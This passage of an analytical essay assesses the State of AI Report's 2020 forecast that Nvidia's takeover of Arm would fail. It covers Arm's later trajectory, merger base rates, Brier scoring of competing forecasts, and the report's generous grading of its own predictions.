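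The companies' warning that only a few rich firms would be able to compete with Intel and AMD in data centres has held up better. Arm attributed its expected growth there to chips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, four of the richest companies in the world. But these four are building on Arm's technology, which is a much better outcome for Arm than the warning described.

Investors have shown some of the impatience that Segars feared. 羅 (2026) reported in *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* that Arm's shares fell about 3.5% after the results because royalties were lower than analysts had expected. Goldman Sachs was advising investors to sell, with a target price of $160 a share. At that price, Arm would still be worth roughly $170 billion, more than four times what Nvidia had agreed to pay.

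The warning therefore looks wrong, though Arm's case is limited evidence of how a listing affects a company. SoftBank still owns most of Arm, so other shareholders have little power to force cuts. The AI boom also increased demand for data-centre chips far beyond what Arm's board could have expected in 2021. With dispersed ownership and ordinary demand, a listed Arm might have behaved more as the companies predicted.

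### Did an independent Arm stay neutral?

The CMA compared Nvidia's proposed ownership of Arm with the conditions at the time, when Arm licensed widely and sold no chips of its own, though it said it would reconsider this baseline if new information came to light. Those conditions have since changed.

In March 2026 Arm launched its own data-centre processor, the AGI CPU. 凤凰网 reported that Arm had orders from several customers, planned the first commercial deliveries for early 2027, and expected up to $2 billion in revenue from the chip over the two financial years to March 2028. Arm will now compete with some of the companies that license its designs. Its profit on chip sales, which was zero in the foreclosure calculation, could now rise above zero, although the sales it expects are tiny compared with Nvidia's.

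SoftBank has also bought Ampere, an Arm customer that designs server processors using Arm's technology. It announced the $6.5 billion cash purchase in March 2025. Sisco (2025), in *SoftBank’s $6.5 Billion Deal for Chip Firm Ampere Wins FTC Nod*, reported that the FTC opened an in-depth investigation and later ended its review on 12 November 2025. By then SoftBank had also acquired Graphcore, the AI chip maker that had objected to Nvidia's purchase of Arm.

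The Ampere decision is weak evidence that the FTC was wrong about Nvidia. The Ampere deal resembled the one the FTC had sued to stop, since it put Arm and a maker of Arm-based server chips under the same majority owner. But Ampere was a much smaller competitor than Nvidia and did not dominate data-centre GPUs, so SoftBank had less to gain from harming Arm's other customers. Ending a review early also does not amount to ruling that a merger is harmless.

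Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial* reported that on 13 October 2026 a federal jury in Delaware found that Arm had breached a licence agreement with Qualcomm and interfered in its business with Meta. The jury awarded only $2 in damages and rejected four of Qualcomm's six claims, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2*. The verdict could matter more than the award suggests, because the judge could still suspend Qualcomm's royalty payments for five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*.

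All this supports Nvidia's argument that an independent Arm would be free to treat customers differently, but it doesn't show that Nvidia would have treated them better. Arm still licenses its technology to companies that compete fiercely with one another. In the three months to September 2026, its customers reported shipping more than 10 billion Arm-based chips for the first time, compared with 22.8 billion in the whole year to March 2020.

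### The world in which the deal closed

Nvidia had argued that owning Arm would help create a serious competitor to x86 in data centres. Arm became one without the purchase, partly because of chips that Nvidia built as a licensee, which weakens Nvidia's argument. Nvidia might have made this happen sooner by paying for more research at Arm, but nobody can know what Arm would have designed with that money.

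It is also impossible to know whether Nvidia would have used Arm against its rivals, because its promised licensing company never opened and the firewalls and equal terms were never tested. The AI boom would have made Nvidia's chip sales more valuable, and so increased the temptation to favour them. It would also have given Google, Amazon and Microsoft more reason to fear depending on Nvidia for their CPUs as well as their GPUs. They might have trusted Nvidia's promises and built the same Arm-based servers, or stayed with x86 and invested in RISC-V.

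## How good a forecast was it?

Hogarth and Benaich marked the Arm prediction correct on 12 October 2021, in the next edition of the State of AI Report, because the purchase "has not completed by its deadline and is under active investigation". The deal was still pending, and the European Union's in-depth investigation, Britain's Phase 2 investigation and the FTC's lawsuit all came later. On 29 October, analysts told Boghani and Nazir (2021) that SoftBank might struggle to find another way to sell Arm if the deal fell through, which they still treated as hypothetical.

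### A grade given too early

The scorecard doesn't specify which deadline applied. The purchase agreement's first termination date had passed in September, but IG (2021) had reported in June that it had been extended to September 2022. The companies' own target for closing was still five months away when the scorecard was published. Only the report's 12-month forecast period had ended without an extension.

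If the prediction meant only that the deal would not close within those 12 months, it was correct but almost useless, since the companies themselves expected to need about 18 months. Few others expected a quick closing either. Analysts at the research firm Forrester expected none before late 2021 in their note on the announcement, *NVIDIA Arms Itself To Terminate Intel’s Processor Dominance*. Most large deals close faster than that. McKinsey's *Decoding deal delays*, an analysis of 808 completed deals worth more than $5 billion each, found that only about 15% of those from 2015 to 2020 took more than a year.

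If the prediction meant that the deal would never close, nobody could grade it until February 2022. The fair grade in October 2021 was "undecided" or, under the State of AI Report's own scheme, a partial hit. The report's 2026 edition gave a partial hit to another prediction, that opposition to data centres would sway American elections, because the elections had not yet taken place.

The report's website now has a better justification for the Arm grade. *The Calls We Got Right* cites the deal's termination in February 2022, although the full scorecard still gives the reason from 2021. So Hogarth and Benaich gave the right grade four months too soon, and their reason would also have applied if the deal had closed on schedule in March 2022.

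### Did most such deals fail?

The bolder prediction is the one worth assessing, and its difficulty depends on how often comparable deals failed. The State of AI Report (2020) had a slide on cross-border takeovers of chip companies, which stated that "the vast majority of acquisitions have been blocked". It listed seven bids before Nvidia's:

| Date | Buyer and target | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
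| December 2016 | Fujian Grand Chip (China) for Aixtron (Germany) | $723 million | US and Germany blocked it |
| September 2017 | Canyon Bridge (China) for Lattice (US) | $1.3 billion | US blocked it |
| March 2018 | Broadcom (formerly based in Singapore) for Qualcomm (US) | $117 billion | US blocked it |
| July 2018 | Qualcomm (US) for NXP (Netherlands) | $44 billion | Qualcomm gave up without Chinese approval |
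| April 2020 | Canyon Bridge (China) for full control of Imagination (UK) | Not listed | UK and US effectively blocked it |
| April 2020 | Nvidia (US) for Mellanox (Israel) | $6.9 billion | China allowed it |
| July 2020 | Siemens (Germany) for Avatar (US) | Not listed | Undecided |

Five of the six decided bids failed (83%), but most of the six are weak evidence about Arm. Three of the failures had Chinese buyers, whom Western governments distrusted for reasons that didn't apply to Nvidia. The fourth, Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm, was hostile, whereas SoftBank wanted to sell Arm. Of the two remaining bids, both by American buyers, one failed and one succeeded. The successful buyer was Nvidia itself, only months earlier, and that deal had needed approval from the same Chinese regulator as the Arm deal.

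The slide also left out large deals that went through. EMSNow's *Nvidia’s $40 Billion ARM Purchase Will Test Current M&A “Ceiling”*, an analysis by the market research firm IC Insights, named two: Avago's $37 billion purchase of Broadcom, agreed in 2015, and SoftBank's $32 billion purchase of Arm in 2016. SoftBank's is an awkward omission, since it also put Arm under a foreign owner. As Kahn (2020), in *Why Nvidia’s purchase of Arm worries the U.K. tech sector*, recalled, the British government was quick to praise that sale. (SoftBank made no chips, though, so it had much less reason to favour some of Arm's customers over others.)

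Both deals came before the first one on Hogarth and Benaich's list, and they could argue that governments had become stricter since. But the German chip maker Infineon completed its purchase of America's Cypress in April 2020, well within the period the list covered. Adding just these three deals would cut the failure rate to five in nine.

IC Insights had a better argument for expecting the deal to fail. It suggested that chip mergers might have hit a ceiling of about $40 billion. Qualcomm's bid for NXP and Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm both exceeded that amount and failed. Nvidia's purchase would have been the largest chip acquisition ever completed, counting the later payment that depended on Arm's results. Two cases are not many, but they were comparable in size.

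Mergers in general fail much less often. McKinsey's *Done deal?* reviewed more than 2,500 deals worth over €1 billion each, announced between 2013 and 2018, and found that the parties had cancelled 265 of them, or about 10%. Deals of €10 billion or more failed more than twice as often as deals of €1 billion to €5 billion. When the buyer offered a mix of cash and shares, as Nvidia did, 17% failed.

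A forecaster using only these figures might have given the Arm deal a one-in-five chance of failing. But the deal needed approval from four authorities, and Nvidia competed with Arm's customers. Both were good reasons to put the chance of failure much higher, and about even odds would have been reasonable in October 2020.

The State of AI Report's website now makes the forecast look harder than the 2020 slide did. Its page on the accuracy of its predictions gives "a specific acquisition collapsing" as an example of a "low base-rate" event, meaning one that rarely happens. If governments really had blocked the vast majority of comparable deals, predicting another failure would have been the safe choice. McKinsey's figures support the website's description of mergers in general, but the Arm deal was riskier than most.

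### How confident were Hogarth and Benaich?

The 2020 report gave no probability. Benaich came closest to giving one when he told CNBC that there was "definitely a non-zero, maybe a high non-zero, chance it doesn't happen," which could mean 20% or 80%.

The prediction's inclusion in the State of AI Report doesn't show how confident the writers were, either. On their website they say they prefer calls that are "wrong in an informative way" to safe ones, so they may have included some that they thought would probably fail. By the time the 2020 report came out, they had graded 14 earlier predictions and counted seven as hits. From this record alone, a reader would have given each new prediction about a 50% chance of coming true.

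The missing number matters because it determines how much credit the forecast earns. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a forecast that the deal would fail, the scores would be:

| Stated chance of failure | Score if the deal fails | Score if it closes |
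|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The deal failed, so a forecast of 90% would have earned an excellent score and 50% a mediocre one. The last column shows the risk of overstating one's confidence. Someone who believed 70% but announced 90% could expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which anyone can get by saying 50%. Announcing 70% would give an expected score of 0.21. Hogarth and Benaich took no such risk, because their scorecard gives a correct prediction the same mark however confident they were.

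### What did other people expect?

Others had doubted the deal before the State of AI Report did. In *Nvidia's bad deal is not yet done*, an opinion piece from the day after the announcement, Clarke (2020) warned that similarly large deals had failed and that this one might too. He predicted that China would stall the deal, and wrote in eeNews Analog that Arm was about to commit "the business-model sin of competing with its customers". On the same day, Bicheno (2020), in *Nvidia will struggle to get regulatory approval for its $40 billion acquisition*, found it hard to see how regulators could approve the sale when so many of Nvidia's direct competitors were Arm's customers.

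Others focused on China. Caixin's *In Depth* (2020) reported on 23 September that analysts thought Beijing might treat the deal as it had treated Qualcomm's bid for NXP. Che's *China has more reason to block Nvidia’s Arm deal than approve it* attributes the view in its title to Gu Wenjun, an analyst at the Shanghai research firm Icwise. Two weeks after the State of AI Report came out, Bill Ray of the research firm Gartner said in Shead's *Nvidia’s $40 Billion Arm Acquisition Could be Targeted by Chinese Regulators* (2020) that China would demand guarantees, some of which Nvidia might be unable to give.

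Some observers were optimistic about the deal. Forrester's analysts thought Britain would probably approve it, as it had approved SoftBank's purchase of Arm, and that antitrust concerns "should be muted". They expected China and the EU to be less welcoming. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a developer conference that he was confident of approval (Ward-Foxton, 2020, *Huang "Confident" Nvidia-Arm Deal Will Get Past Regulators*).

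So the prediction was neither new nor unusual. Hogarth and Benaich were more definite than most of the other sceptics, who wrote that the deal "may" fail or "will struggle". They deserve some credit for that, because a definite prediction can be clearly wrong.

Numerical forecasts came later. In December 2020, a question on the deal opened on Foretell, a crowd-forecasting project run by CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security. The archived page, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will NVIDIA acquire Arm by March 31, 2022?* (2020), records 141 forecasters and a final estimate of 21% in August 2021, down from 51% in January.

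Analysts at the bank Citigroup were more pessimistic. In April 2021, they put the chance that every country would approve the deal at about 10%, as Tom's Hardware's *Citi Gives Nvidia's Arm Purchase a 10% Chance of Approval* reported. Their main reason was that Nvidia had announced Grace, a processor that would compete with those of Arm's licensees, although Britain had also just intervened on security grounds. In June, Citigroup's Atif Malik raised the figure to 30% after Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek backed the deal. Malik expected Britain to approve it eventually and thought China's approval would be harder to get.

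| Date | Forecaster | Chance of the deal going through | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Foretell's crowd | 51% | 0.26 |
| April 2021 | Citigroup | 10% | 0.01 |
| June 2021 | Citigroup | 30% | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | Foretell's crowd | 21% | 0.04 |

Foretell's question had a deadline of 31 March 2022 and Citigroup's estimates had none, so the scores are not strictly comparable. In January, three months after Hogarth and Benaich made their prediction, a crowd of several dozen hobbyist and professional forecasters thought the deal about as likely to close on time as not. Hogarth and Benaich's forecast was better than the crowd's if they privately put the chance of failure at 70% or more, and equally good if they put it at 50%.

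By December 2021, the deal's failure was easy to predict. Gartner's Alan Priestley thought the deal was "highly unlikely" to go through, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s $40 billion Arm acquisition is now ‘highly unlikely’ to go through*.

### Were they right for the right reasons?

The forecast's reasoning was only partly right. Hogarth and Benaich stressed technological sovereignty, while the regulators' published cases and the complaints of Arm's customers rested mostly on competition. Fortune's *Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm protest Nvidia’s acquisition of Arm* (2021) reported in February that the three companies had asked American antitrust officials to intervene because the deal would harm competition. Bicheno's argument, that regulators would not let Nvidia own a supplier its rivals depended on, was much closer to the case the FTC eventually brought.

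The FTC's lawsuit is a serious problem for the sovereignty explanation. A US agency sued to stop a leading US company from buying a foreign one. An AI nationalist in Washington would have wanted the deal to close, because it would have brought valuable technology under American control.

Sovereignty fits Britain and China better. The British minister raised national security, though her published concerns overlapped with the competition case. Chinese chip makers feared American control of Arm. If China was going to refuse the deal or stall until the contract expired, Hogarth and Benaich were right about at least one of the four authorities. China's regulator never published a decision, so nobody outside it can check what it would have done.

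The 2020 State of AI Report also included the competition argument, in a slide on Hermann Hauser that cited his warning about Arm's neutrality, but it presented this as his opinion and did not build on it. The website now combines the two arguments, saying that AI computing was "too strategically important for neutral chip infrastructure to change hands quietly". That is a better explanation than the one Hogarth gave CNBC in 2020.

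### The rest of their record

Hogarth and Benaich graded five of their eight predictions from 2020 as correct, one as partly correct and two as wrong. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 31 forecasters answered the question *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020). Their median answer was about four, and half of the crowd's probability lay between three and five. If Hogarth and Benaich had left the Arm prediction undecided, the number graded correct would have been four, in line with the median.

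Across all editions up to 2026, the State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses in 69 graded predictions. That is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. The report grades its own predictions, and the Arm prediction is not the only one it graded generously. In 2021 it predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It counted as a hit a model that scored 89.53% against 90.88% and had about a fifth of the parameters. The website also says predictions are never edited after publication, but the scorecard notes that the 2024 edition broadened one about an AI company buying a chip maker to "acquires or builds", and then marked it correct.

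The State of AI Report publishes a reason with every grade, so anyone can find these cases. It also admits that it predicts dealmakers and governments less well than technology, and the Arm prediction depended on both dealmakers and governments. The website lists the prediction under hardware, where only three of the eight predictions made from 2018 to 2024 were hits.

The State of AI Report's three other predictions about deals were wrong. In 2018 it predicted that Chinese and American technology companies would spend more than $5 billion on European machine-learning companies within a year. In 2021 it predicted that a large company would buy one of five named AI chip startups, and in 2022 that a prominent chip startup would close or sell for less than half its last valuation. All three were predictions that something would happen, whereas the Arm prediction was that a sale would not go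 through.

The most relevant failed prediction is the 2018 one that a rich country's government would block an American or Chinese takeover of a leading machine-learning company. It came from the same theory as the Arm forecast, but it required a government to act, while the 2020 wording required only that Nvidia not complete the purchase. The Arm deal would not have met the 2018 wording, because the companies withdrew before any authority had prohibited the sale.
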